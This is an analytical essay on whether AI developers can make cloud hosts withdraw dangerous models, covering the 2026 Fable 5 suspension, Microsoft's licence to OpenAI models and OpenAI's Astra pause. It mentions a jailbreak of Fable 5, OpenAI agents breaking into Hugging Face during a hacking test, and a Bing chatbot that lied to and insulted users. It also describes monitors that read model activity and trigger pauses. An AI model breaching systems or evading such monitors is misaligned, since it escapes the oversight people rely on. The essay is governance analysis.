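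The hosts' published retirement dates did not protect customers from the shutdown. AWS's model page gives 9 June 2027 as the earliest end of life for Fable 5, with a legacy period of at least six months, and Google's gives 8 June 2027 as the earliest retirement date. If the same terms applied at launch, a customer who read those dates as a guarantee of a year's uninterrupted service would have been wrong within days.

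### The argument over the danger

Anthropic published its objection the same evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It complained that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern and that officials had described the evidence only verbally. Anthropic believed the order was based on a narrow jailbreak that had revealed a few minor, previously known flaws, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without any jailbreak.

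Anthropic argued more broadly that recalling a model whenever someone finds a narrow jailbreak would stop nearly every new release, because it expects that determined users can find one for any company's model. Testers, including the American and British governments, had spent thousands of hours before the launch without finding a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted it to use a transparent process set out in statute and based on technical facts.

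David Sacks, a technology adviser to President Trump, gave the fullest public defence of the order, quoted in *Anthropic’s Mythos-Class Fable Shutdown Raises Questions About Sovereignty and AI Continuity* (Willing, 2026). He argued that Fable is Mythos with guardrails, so if the guardrails fail, people who shouldn't have Mythos get its hacking abilities. He added that Anthropic had itself promoted the idea that Mythos was a cyberweapon, and that the company was responsible for patching any vulnerability, big or small.

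An official told Axios that the administration did not treat other companies' models as a similar threat because none exceeded the bar Mythos had set. The official added that any model at that level would have to go through the government first. Officials soon asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

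Officials also seem to have had worries beyond the jailbreak. Nolan (2026) lists concern about unauthorised Chinese access among the reported reasons. Herrera and Nolan, citing *The Washington Post*, report that the government approved a list of 111 organisations for access to Mythos and that Anthropic then told officials it had added about 50 more. One of the additions was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of links to China. Some reports named the company as SK Telecom, which denied that the suspicion had any basis. The National Security Agency was reportedly pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 launched.

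Sacks's argument depends on whether this jailbreak gave people Mythos's special abilities, and the evidence suggests it did not. Anthropic later tested several weaker models on the flaws in Amazon's report, and they found the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, which Anthropic's first statement did not mention. But every model Anthropic tested could write such code too, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model.

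Anthropic was testing its own defence, but two outside experts reached similar conclusions. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and had received the report from Anthropic, told Axios that the government's response was out of line with the report's contents. Andrew Morris of the security firm GreyNoise Intelligence, whom GeekWire quotes from *The Wall Street Journal*, said the report showed Fable finding bugs in at least four programs but was "still a long way from dangerous cybersecurity information".

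Officials did not have those tests on 12 June. They had known about the jailbreak for roughly a day and could not be sure what else it allowed. They could lift a suspension later, but nobody could undo a successful attack on a bank. This was a reasonable argument for a short pause while experts looked at the evidence, but a weaker one for suspending the models for 18 days or for giving Anthropic a 90-minute ultimatum without saying what the threat was.

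### The return

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a select group of American organisations, which Bove puts at more than 100 companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the export controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own services on 1 July. Anthropic was still negotiating wider access to Mythos 5 for its other Glasswing partners, some of them abroad.

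Fable 5 returned quickly to Bedrock. Classmethod, a Japanese cloud consultancy, got a reply from the model there at 15:50 Japan time on 1 July (2:50 am Eastern), a little over 18 days after Amazon's notice that it was being taken off. According to Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026), AWS listed the model as active in five regions, up from two in a test the day after launch. However, requests through Bedrock's global routing option failed, and a second interface did not recognise the model.

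Such a fast return suggests that AWS either kept the weights through the suspension or could reload them within hours. Amazon's notice mentioned only revoking access, and neither Anthropic nor the published accounts of the directive mention deleting the weights. The episode therefore tested only whether hosts could end access.

| Service | Who probably had to act | When access ended | When access returned |
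|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own service | Anthropic | 9:59 pm on 12 June for one API customer | 1 July |
| Amazon Bedrock | Amazon | Notice at 9:26 pm on 12 June | Working by 2:50 am on 1 July |
| Google Cloud, Google managed | Google | No published time | No published time |
| Microsoft Foundry | Anthropic | No published time | No published time |
| GitHub Copilot | Anthropic | Notice dated 12 June | Post dated 1 July |

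*Times are US Eastern.*

GitHub announced in a post dated 1 July, which traeai (2026) reproduces, that Fable 5 was available in Copilot again. The restoration dates for Google and Foundry are less clear. GovCon Wire described restoration on all three big clouds as still under way that Wednesday, and Google Cloud's release feed, *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* (2026), which runs to mid-August, has no entry for the model's return.

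The terms of the models' return were largely promises Anthropic made to the government. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but also blocked more harmless programming requests. When the classifier blocks a request, Anthropic notifies the user and sends the request to Opus 4.8 instead. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extraordinarily strong. The center is the AI testing body of the Commerce Department, which had issued the order and was worried about the safeguards.

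Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, to notify it quickly of significant jailbreaks, and to set aside staff and computing power for joint research. It described these as commitments and did not call them conditions for lifting the controls, but it had an obvious reason to offer them after losing its best model for more than two weeks.

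Anthropic did not announce separate safety terms for each cloud. One of the failed requests in Classmethod's test returned an error about data retention, so AWS was evidently still requiring customers to accept the data retention rule before using the model. Prices and allowances differed more. Subscribers to Anthropic's own plans could use Fable 5 for up to half their weekly limit until 7 July and then needed usage credits.

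The dispute does not seem to have made the hosts wary of Anthropic. Microsoft made Claude in Foundry generally available on 29 June, while Fable 5 was still offline, and Google began selling a new model, Claude Sonnet 5, the next day. Virtualization Review's *As Mythos & Fable Flounder from Feds, Claude Flies on Foundry* (2026) contrasts the Foundry release with the suspension.

### Amazon's position

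Amazon had at least four interests in what happened. It hosted Fable 5 on Bedrock and earned money from its use there. It had invested $13 billion in Anthropic since 2023 and planned to invest up to $20 billion more. It trains its own Nova models, which compete with Claude. Its researchers had also found the jailbreak that its chief executive then reported to the government.

Amazon's interests conflict, so they don't suggest an obvious motive. It competes with Anthropic and might gain if Anthropic stumbled, but as an investor it stood to lose far more, because Anthropic had just filed for a stock-market listing and a government ban on its best model was unlikely to help the share price. Amazon also sells cloud services to many public agencies, so it has good reason to keep officials' trust. Its spokesperson cited that role, telling reporters that governments often seek the company's advice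 on security risks and that it does not share the details.

The sources familiar with Amazon also said that Jassy told Bessent the worry covered the cyber abilities of all frontier models, including those from other developers. If so, Jassy may have wanted a general conversation, but the order that followed applied to only one company. Herrera and Nolan found it unclear whether he expected export controls. They also report that Amazon later stepped back from the negotiations, and that some of its employees joked that the company had "snitched".

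Amazon's researchers knew about the jailbreak by 11 June at the latest, and the company warned the treasury secretary about Fable 5 while still selling it. There is no sign that Amazon suspended the model on Bedrock before Anthropic asked it to on the evening of 12 June, although AWS's usual terms let it end a service without notice in an emergency. Amazon may have judged that the jailbreak was not an emergency, or that the decision belonged to Anthropic or the government.

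The government could therefore act on a host's finding, but the host did not act on it alone. Hosts are well placed to notice problems because they have security teams and access to the models, and on Bedrock they can also see the traffic. This is uncomfortable for developers, because a partner that learns about a weakness can report it to officials before the two companies have agreed how serious it is.

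Amazon and Anthropic remained partners. Amazon worked with Anthropic and the government to review the report, and in September AWS began offering the successor model, Fable 5.1, on both Bedrock and Claude Platform on AWS (AWS, 2026). The two companies had also built Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a system that will let eligible customers use Anthropic's most restricted models while keeping their data in a cloud environment they control.

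### If the developer had acted on its own finding

The June shutdown showed that Amazon can remove a specific model from Bedrock in every region while leaving the other Claude models running. It did so on a Friday night, within about four hours of an order that came with no published warning. Google can evidently remove a model too, though how fast is unclear. Both companies would still be able to do this if the next request came from a developer's safety team without a government letter.

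The hosts would have different reasons for agreeing. Suppose Anthropic's own researchers had found a serious jailbreak on 11 June, the government had taken no interest, and Anthropic had asked Amazon and Google to remove Fable 5 everywhere. Suppose also that Amazon's researchers had reviewed the evidence and judged the jailbreak minor, much as Anthropic did with the real report. Amazon would then have to choose between its partner's request and customers who had built products on the model, some of whom may have paid in advance. It could no longer tell them that the law left it no choice, though its unpublished contract with Anthropic might still oblige it to remove the model.

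Nobody had to argue about that contract in June, because the hosts could cite the order to any customer who complained, and the threat of penalties gave Anthropic a reason to insist. Amazon was also unlikely to object, since it had raised the alarm. Its quick cooperation is therefore weak evidence about what a reluctant host would do.

Anthropic's behaviour is mixed evidence of its willingness to pause or withdraw a model. A source close to the company told Herrera and Nolan that, a few weeks earlier, it had quickly cut off a telecommunications company's access to Mythos when the government asked. It lost one customer by doing so. When officials asked it to withdraw Fable 5 from everyone, it did not comply until they ordered it to. A person familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that none of this would have happened if, instead of dismissing the problem, Anthropic had fixed it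 or paused access.

Anthropic had decent grounds for thinking the finding was minor, and its later tests mostly supported that view. Its refusal doesn't show that it would also refuse after a finding it believed was serious. But someone has to decide within hours whether a finding is serious, and on 12 June that was Anthropic, which had a three-day-old flagship model and a stock-market listing to protect.

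Anthropic has since started working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a shared scale for judging jailbreaks. Anthropic proposes to score each jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to discover. A common score could make it harder for a developer and a host to disagree about the same evidence. For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic promises to start deploying "preliminary mitigations" as soon as it has confirmed the severity. The proposal covers how developers should respond, but it does not commit a host to removing a model at any score.

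## Microsoft's rights over OpenAI's models, and the GPT-4 release in India

When Anthropic asked Amazon to remove Fable 5 in June 2026, neither company suggested that Amazon had any right to keep it. Microsoft has a stronger claim to OpenAI's models, because it serves them from its own machines and also holds a licence to use them through 2032. If OpenAI withdrew a model it had found to be dangerous, Microsoft might be legally entitled to keep serving it. The companies' published summaries of their agreement don't mention a safety clause that would settle the matter.

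Microsoft has gone ahead without OpenAI's safety process in one known case. In 2022, it tested GPT-4 on users in India without approval from the two companies' joint safety board.

### How Microsoft came to hold a licence

Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, and a year later it took an exclusive licence to GPT-3, an early language model. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, explained the strategy in May 2026 when he testified in *Musk v. Altman*. In that lawsuit Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, accuses the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, of betraying its charitable mission, and Microsoft of helping them. According to GeekWire, Nadella testified that Microsoft couldn't build one supercomputer for itself and another for OpenAI, so it diverted scarce computing power from its own AI teams. He said this created "a massive dependency on OpenAI", and he wanted to be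 sure Microsoft could use the intellectual property from the partnership. In an internal email from April 2022, he had worried that Microsoft would become IBM and OpenAI would become the next Microsoft. IBM had let Microsoft, then a small supplier, provide the operating system for its personal computers, and it later lost control of that market.

The licence therefore partly protects Microsoft against losing OpenAI, so Microsoft is unlikely to have let OpenAI cancel it at will. If OpenAI did negotiate a right to suspend Microsoft's use of a model, that right is probably narrow.

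In January 2025 Microsoft (2025) said it had rights through 2030 to use OpenAI's models and infrastructure in products such as Copilot, its AI assistant. OpenAI's API was also exclusive to Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft acts as a host when it sells API access on Azure, but it uses a model for its own business when it builds that model into Copilot. OpenAI would have to end both uses to withdraw a model fully, and cancelling the hosting arrangement would not necessarily end Microsoft's licence to use the model in its own products.

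### The October 2025 agreement

The companies signed a new agreement when OpenAI restructured as a for-profit company, and OpenAI (2025) and Microsoft (2025) published almost identical summaries of it on 28 October. Several of its terms depend on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which loosely means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.

| What Microsoft may use | How long the right lasts |
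|---|---|
| OpenAI's models and products | Through 2032 |
| Confidential methods for developing models, and models intended only for internal use or research | Until an expert panel verifies AGI, or through 2030, whichever comes first |
| Model architecture, weights, and the code for running and fine-tuning models | No separate date published, but probably through 2032 |

The summary excludes weights and inference code from its definition of "research IP", which works in Microsoft's favour. Microsoft could lose its rights to research IP by 2030, but the summary states that it "retains these non-Research IP rights". The Decoder also concludes that Microsoft still has rights to the architectures and weights. The supercomputing specialist Glenn Lockwood finds the terms unclear and wonders whether Microsoft holds both kinds of right for different periods. That seems the most natural reading,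 because a licence to the models through 2032 would be of little use without the weights needed to run them.

The summary is less clear about models that OpenAI keeps to itself. If OpenAI trained a model purely for research, Microsoft's shorter right would apply. But if OpenAI released a model, discovered a danger and then restricted the model to its own laboratory, it could argue that the model was now for research only. Microsoft could reply that OpenAI had made the model for customers, so the longer right still applied. OpenAI would gain little by winning this argument in 2026, since Microsoft's research rights haven't expired either.

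The summary mentions safety only once, where it says that Microsoft's rights now include models made after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails". This could mean that Microsoft must add its own protections before it uses such a model, that OpenAI need only hand over a version with protections built in, or that Microsoft loses the right to use the model if the protections fail. OpenAI could use the phrase to force a withdrawal only under the last reading, and the summary does not explain who decides whether guardrails are appropriate. The phrase also does not apply to models that fall short of AGI, so it might not cover a model that could help a novice make a dangerous virus but couldn't do most people's jobs.

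OpenAI also gave up a blunter way of limiting the licence. Under the earlier arrangement, Microsoft's rights covered only technology from before AGI, and OpenAI's board could decide when the company had reached it. The original idea was to let OpenAI keep its most powerful systems out of commercial hands, including Microsoft's. But Willison's history of the clause describes documents that tied AGI to about $100 billion in profits, which would have made it harder for the board to invoke the clause on safety grounds alone. Since October 2025, an independent panel has had to verify any declaration that OpenAI has reached AGI, and Microsoft keeps its rights to the models even if the panel agrees.

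*Vow renewal in Silicon Valley* (2026), a post on the intellectual property law blog IPKat, reads the agreement as less generous to Microsoft, with most of its rights expiring once the panel verifies AGI or 2032 arrives, apart from access to post-AGI models with guardrails. But under the companies' own wording, Microsoft may use models and products through 2032 whether or not the panel verifies AGI before then. The post is more persuasive when it complains that the length of some of these rights depends on a technological event judged by a private panel that is not accountable to the public.

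Microsoft may also use OpenAI's intellectual property to build its own AGI. Until someone declares AGI, models it develops this way are subject to limits on computing power, but these are much higher than the computing power of the systems used to train the leading models of 2025. A withdrawal might therefore leave some of OpenAI's technology in use. The published terms don't show whether Microsoft would have to stop using a model it had already trained with the help of one that OpenAI later withdrew.

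### The April 2026 amendment

The companies amended the agreement on 27 April 2026. According to Microsoft (2026), Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. OpenAI can sell all its products through any cloud, though they will "ship first on Azure" unless Microsoft "cannot and chooses not to" support the capabilities they need.

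Losing exclusivity doesn't reduce what Microsoft may do with OpenAI's models. It mainly increases the number of companies OpenAI might need to contact in an emergency. When Azure was the only outside cloud selling OpenAI's API, OpenAI had to persuade one host to stop offering a model, but it may now have to persuade several, and any of them could be slow.

The amendment probably gives OpenAI a little more bargaining power. If Microsoft ignored a safety request, OpenAI could encourage customers to move to Amazon or another host, which it could not do so easily while Azure had exclusive rights. This would hurt Microsoft commercially without ending its right to use the model.

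OpenAI's promise to ship first on Azure does not appear to oblige it to ship anything. The promise sets the order in which clouds get a product, so OpenAI could pause a model before release without breaking the published terms. But it might make a cautious release harder. A developer worried about a new model might want to offer it for a few weeks only on its own service, which it can shut down without a partner's cooperation. Whether OpenAI can do that depends on what "first" means, which the announcement does not make clear.

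OpenAI (2026) published the same terms, and neither company's text mentions AGI, the expert panel or safety guardrails. October's guardrails wording may still be in the contract, since the companies amended their agreement and did not announce dropping it. Or they may have removed it along with other terms that depended on AGI. For example, OpenAI's payments to Microsoft no longer depend on OpenAI's technological progress.

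### Terms missing from the announcements

The two summaries leave out most of what someone would need to know to judge whether OpenAI could withdraw a model from Microsoft:

- whether OpenAI can suspend Microsoft's use of a model on safety grounds, and how quickly Microsoft would have to comply
- whether Microsoft would have to delete the weights of a withdrawn model, or could keep them for its own research
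- when OpenAI must hand over a new model, and whether it can refuse
- who would settle a disagreement about the danger

GeekWire's account of Nadella's court appearance doesn't fill these gaps. It covers why Microsoft invested, the returns it expected and its views on who should join OpenAI's board, but mentions no clause about suspending a model. The contract may still contain one, which could emerge in a trial exhibit or a securities filing. The two short announcements are weak evidence either way, because they were written largely to reassure customers and investors, and neither company had much reason to remind customers that the model they were paying for might become unavailable.

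If the contract does not cover whether OpenAI can stop Microsoft using a model, American law would probably favour Microsoft. In *Asset Marketing Systems v. Gagnon* (2008), a federal appeals court held that a programmer could not make a marketing company stop using software he had written for it, because the company had paid for its licence. The parties in that case had no written licence, while Microsoft and OpenAI have a long and expensive one that may well cover the point. But OpenAI would probably need a clause that let it stop Microsoft, and could not rely on owning the model.

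### Whether Microsoft could keep serving a withdrawn model

After OpenAI's board fired Altman in November 2023, customers worried that the company might collapse. Nadella told the journalist Kara Swisher that they had no need to worry even if OpenAI disappeared, because Microsoft had the rights, people, computing power and data to continue the work itself.

He was trying to calm customers during a crisis, and the companies have changed their agreement at least three times since then. He was also talking about OpenAI vanishing, not about OpenAI asking Microsoft to stop. But if Microsoft could serve and develop the models without OpenAI's help, it had the weights and believed it had the right to use them. The later agreements extended that right by two years and widened it to post-AGI models, so the case that Microsoft could ignore a withdrawal is stronger now than in 2023.

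The first argument for the opposite view is that the companies may have agreed to safety terms privately. Microsoft and OpenAI ran a joint safety board for years but didn't mention it in either the October or the April announcement. Their commercial summaries have evidently left out some safety arrangements, and there may be others. The reference to "appropriate safety guardrails" also suggests that the lawyers discussed safety in more detail than the companies have published.

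Microsoft would also have practical reasons to comply. If it kept serving a model that OpenAI had publicly called dangerous, and someone then used the model in an attack, the victims' lawyers could easily prove that Microsoft knew about the risk. Its reputation would suffer too, particularly since its recent public statements would make it awkward to explain why it had ignored OpenAI's attempt to stop the model. In October 2026 its president, Brad Smith, complained that AI faces lighter safety rules than milk and called for global regulation that includes an emergency brake for AI developers (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft president says AI faces fewer safety rules than milk*).

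Microsoft's *Our 2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) states that the company itself reviewed every flagship model it added to the Azure service for OpenAI's models, so its staff might reach the same conclusion as OpenAI's, or reach it sooner. Microsoft's safety framework also includes a pledge to pause, but this is a weaker safeguard. Microsoft tests a model for early signs of dangerous abilities if laws on frontier AI cover the model, or if Microsoft has fine-tuned it with more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. An OpenAI model that Microsoft serves unchanged doesn't clearly meet either condition, because those laws put their main duties on the company that trained the model.

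Microsoft also has a reason to heed OpenAI's safety warnings because it depends on OpenAI's future models. If it ignored a warning, it could expect slower help with the next release, whatever the contract required. This reason was probably strong in 2023, when Microsoft had few good alternatives, but it is weaker now that Microsoft sells Claude through Foundry and is free to pursue AGI alone or with other companies. Microsoft's shareholding matters more. It owned roughly 27 percent of OpenAI's for-profit company after the restructuring, a stake it valued at about $135 billion, so a disaster involving an OpenAI model would cost it a great deal. But the same stake gives Microsoft a reason to doubt that a profitable model is dangerous.

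These considerations make Microsoft very unlikely to cite its licence and refuse openly if the danger is obvious, for example if OpenAI showed that a model was guiding amateurs through the production of a nerve agent. The licence matters more when the evidence is disputed. Microsoft could then delay without refusing, by asking for more tests, offering to add a filter, or giving its customers a month to find a replacement, and OpenAI might have no contractual way to hurry it. If the model is dangerous, a month's delay could do nearly as much harm as a refusal.

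### The Deployment Safety Board

Microsoft and OpenAI created a procedure for settling such questions before a release. In a document for the British government's AI summit, Microsoft (2023) described a joint Deployment Safety Board whose processes the companies had set up in 2021. A model that crossed an agreed capability threshold had to be reviewed before its first release or before either company put it into another product.

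The two companies' teams documented in detail for the board how they had identified, measured and reduced the model's risks, sometimes with help from outside testers. Microsoft then did its own review of the model inside the finished product, where it could add filters and other protections. Microsoft told the British government that several frontier models, including GPT-4, had gone through the joint process.

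Microsoft did not explain who sat on the board, how it reached decisions or what happened if its members disagreed. It described the board as a check before release and mentioned no role for it in withdrawing a model later. The board's authority in practice seems to have depended on both companies bringing their models to it.

### GPT-4 in India

Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* dates a public test of Microsoft's Bing search chatbot in India, under the code name "Sidney", to November 2022. Some users complained about its behaviour before most people had heard of the chatbot. Fortune (2023) also found that people in India appeared to have used it months before it became notorious in the United States.

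The reports from early 2023 didn't establish which model these users were talking to. The model's identity became important because GPT-4 was then OpenAI's most capable model, and OpenAI did not release it publicly until March 2023. If the Indian test used GPT-4, ordinary people were using a new frontier model before the joint board had finished reviewing it.

Microsoft tested GPT-4 through Bing in India in 2022 without clearance from the joint board and without telling users which model they were using, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026). The article summarises the fullest account of the test, an April 2026 investigation for *The New Yorker* by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, who drew on internal documents and more than 100 interviews. OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test. Tasha McCauley, a member of OpenAI's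 board of directors, learned about it informally after a board meeting at which Altman had not mentioned it. Jacob Hilton, a researcher at OpenAI, said the breach was "kind of completely ignored".

It is unclear how much OpenAI's leaders knew. Madhyamam reports that Microsoft did not disclose the test to them at the time, but also that OpenAI had advised against it, so presumably somebody at OpenAI knew of the plan. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of reporting by the journalist Keach Hagey, says Altman failed to tell the directors about the test, which suggests that he found out at some point. The accounts agree that Microsoft went ahead without the joint board's approval and that OpenAI's own directors did not hear about the test through any official channel.

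Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, testified about the episode in May 2026 after Musk's lawyers called her as a witness. Piedmont Exedra reports that she was one of three people that day whose testimony suggested OpenAI was not properly fulfilling its mission. According to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* (2026), Campbell said the model itself did not present a huge risk, but she worried about the precedent because the company needed reliable safety habits "as the technology gets more powerful".

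Campbell's view of the risk is fairly credible. She was a witness for the side that wanted OpenAI's safety record to look bad, and a frightening story about GPT-4 would have helped that side more. She also conceded to OpenAI's lawyers that she thought OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of Musk's company, xAI. GPT-4 later reached a huge number of people without causing a catastrophe, which also supports her view. But nobody could have been sure of that outcome in 2022, and the board was meant to check for risks before release.

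### Microsoft's account

Microsoft's explanation has changed. In February 2023, after journalists asked about the complaints from India, a spokesperson told Semafor that the company had begun testing a chat feature there in late 2020, "based on earlier models". This may have been accurate about how the tests began, but it would have led most readers to think that GPT-4 was not involved.

Later, a Microsoft spokesman, Frank Shaw, told *The New York Times* that the tests in India had not used GPT-4. Microsoft eventually confirmed that they had. The company may have been confused, since Bing was mixing several models and the Indian tests had run for two years. Still, it is worrying that a host could not, or would not, publicly give an accurate answer about which frontier model it had served to users.

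In its 2023 document for the British government, Microsoft correctly named GPT-4 as a model that had gone through the joint review. But its description of the board left out that some Microsoft users had reportedly tried the model before the review. An official who read the document would have concluded that the process had worked.

OpenAI also had doubts about Microsoft's wider release of Bing's new chatbot in February 2023. According to *The Wall Street Journal*, as Techyes retells it, OpenAI's team warned Microsoft to move slowly because reducing the number of inaccurate and strange replies might take time. Microsoft launched it anyway. Within days, the chatbot's replies to users included insults, lies and a declaration of love to a *New York Times* columnist.

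Microsoft responded quickly once the problem was public. It limited conversations to five turns, because the chatbot behaved worst in long ones, and relaxed the limit as it improved the system. This is modest evidence that Microsoft cares about its reputation and can restrict a product within days. It also suggests that Microsoft's first instinct was to add a limit and keep the product running, and a developer that wanted a complete withdrawal might get the same response.

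### What OpenAI could have done about it

Microsoft ran the test in India without the board's approval, but it did not refuse to withdraw the model, because OpenAI never ordered it to end the test, as far as anyone has reported. The published accounts also don't establish that a contract required the board's approval, so Microsoft may have broken a contract or only an understanding between the two companies.

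The episode shows that Microsoft had everything it needed to serve an unreleased OpenAI model. If Microsoft went ahead after OpenAI had advised against it, as *The New Yorker* reports, advice wasn't enough to stop a fairly low-stakes experiment. Microsoft would have lost very little by waiting a few weeks for the board. It would lose far more by withdrawing a model that thousands of businesses depend on, so its failure to wait in 2022 is a bad sign for OpenAI's ability to get a hosted model withdrawn.

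OpenAI's directors also didn't know about the GPT-4 release in India while it was happening. A developer can only stop a deployment it knows about, and OpenAI still has little independent view of how Microsoft uses its models, because Microsoft doesn't share customers' prompts with it. If a future model were running in a small test inside a Microsoft product, OpenAI might withdraw the model from Foundry without ever learning about the test.

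OpenAI seems to have been careless with the joint board as well. Hagey reports that Altman told OpenAI's directors in winter 2022 that the joint board had approved three contested additions to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that it had approved only one. Particle.news' *Mira Murati Testifies Sam Altman Misled Her on Safety Review* reports that Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that Altman was not truthful about whether another new model needed the board's review. These accusations come from people who had fallen out with Altman or had reason to criticise him. If they are true, both OpenAI and Microsoft treated the review as optional, and Microsoft would have had less reason to take OpenAI's objections seriously.

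More charitably, the response may have been weak because confronting Microsoft over a small test seemed unreasonable. The board was new, the model was not very dangerous, and OpenAI relied on Microsoft for money and computing power. Safety rules often lose their force this way. Each breach is too small to justify a dispute with an important partner, and after a few breaches neither side expects the rule to hold. Campbell's remark about precedents presumably referred to this.

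### Whether the board still exists

It is unclear whether the Deployment Safety Board still operates. Microsoft described it in the present tense in October 2023 and expected it to "evolve over time". Neither company appears to have announced the board's closure, and neither mentioned it when they rewrote their agreement in 2025 and 2026. The trial testimony about the board concerns events from several years ago.

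Microsoft and OpenAI each now describe their own release checks. OpenAI (2025) says its Safety and Security Committee could already delay major releases before the restructuring. When the OpenAI Foundation appointed the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano to the committee, it said the committee's remit covered safety and security "across all of OpenAI". The test in India, however, took place at Microsoft.

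Microsoft has greatly expanded its internal reviews. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) counts nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features between July 2025 and June 2026, and more than 450 reviews of sensitive uses. A team that wanted to put an unreleased model into Bing today would probably face more questions than in 2022. However, Microsoft's employees would ask those questions, and Microsoft would decide whether the answers were good enough.

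Two separate reviews might catch more problems than one joint board, because each company could spot something the other missed. That helps before a release, when either company can hold a model back from its own customers, but much less if OpenAI wants to withdraw a model that Microsoft's reviewers think is safe. A joint board would at least let the two companies argue about the evidence before either invoked the contract.

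## OpenAI's pause on Astra before its release

In August 2026, OpenAI slowed work on its Astra model because it thought the model might be dangerously good at hacking. No customers were using Astra yet, so OpenAI didn't need a host to take anything down. Within about a month, OpenAI had released the model as GPT-6 Astra, and Microsoft and Amazon were selling it. OpenAI could probably have stopped Astra on its own in early August, but by mid-September it would have needed both companies' help to withdraw it.

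### The Critical level

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is the company's safety framework, and Critical is its highest level of danger. A model is Critical for cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find zero-days, which are flaws that a program's makers don't know about, in many well-protected real-world systems. It can also turn them into working attacks of every severity without human help.
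- It can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, from start to finish, when someone gives it only a general goal.

OpenAI had placed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, one level lower, at High.

The first version of the framework set firmer limits. OpenAI (2023) used four risk levels, from low to critical, and scored each model with and without its safeguards. The company could release a model only if the risk with safeguards was medium or lower, and could not develop it further if that risk was critical.

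The version of the Preparedness Framework in force in August 2026 dates from April 2025. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that the company cut the levels to two, High and Critical. A High model needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before OpenAI deploys it. A Critical model also needs them during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. The framework also requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

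The 2025 text still includes a requirement to stop, but OpenAI can lift it by writing a standard and meeting it. The text also sets no fixed limit on how risky a released model can be. The 2023 rules would have required OpenAI to argue that its safeguards reduced Astra's risk to medium, whereas the 2025 rules required it to judge the safeguards sufficient. OpenAI makes the judgment under both sets of rules. A group of its safety leaders makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership decides.

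### What OpenAI paused

OpenAI had already stopped some research in July, after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while taking a hacking test. Astra was not involved.

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical, a conclusion it had reached the night before. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and let the rest continue.

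OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes in more detail the pauses that followed the break-in and the Astra finding. Several of the pauses involved reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and the developer's software rewards good results.

| Work that OpenAI stopped | When it resumed |
|---|---|
| Research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools that reach the internet | Case by case, under new controls |
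| Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | After two weeks, at a smaller scale |
| The largest planned run of reinforcement learning | 28 August |
| Astra work that did not meet the new security rules | As each piece of work met them |
| Some smaller experimental training runs | Still on hold on 1 September |

OpenAI paused only part of its work on Astra. It kept running training and tests that met the new rules, and moved safety research into the more secure environments first. The longest delay it described was to the largest training run, which affected future versions of Astra more than the one it was about to release.

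On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model was Critical. Astra had scored 100 percent on a public test of writing attacks that exploit known flaws. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. Astra did far better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol and found two previously unknown flaws during it. In tests led by experts, Astra also built an attack that took control of a computer when the browser opened a file.

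In the same post, OpenAI judged that its safeguards were good enough for release. It began releasing Astra two days later, 27 days after its first public warning. OpenAI does not say when it had planned to launch the model, so outsiders cannot tell how much of those 27 days was a real delay. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* notes that Anthropic, Meta and Google all updated their leading models the same week. OpenAI therefore had a commercial reason not to wait much longer.

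### The new safeguards

Inside the company, OpenAI put the work in more isolated environments, encrypted saved copies of the model and limited who could use them. It also widened its monitoring, which had not covered every research run that used tools. Detectors now examine the model's internal activity as it produces each word or part of a word, and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which alert staff if they find a likely breach of a critical security boundary. Staff are then expected to pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of the activity it covers.

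OpenAI also changed the model itself. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to bypass the hacking restrictions, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI limited the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers and planned to extend them to more people working in cyberdefence. It also added a monitor for customers' tasks. In ChatGPT, the monitor may pause a task and ask the user to review it, but when a customer's program calls the model through OpenAI's API, the monitor stops the task instead.

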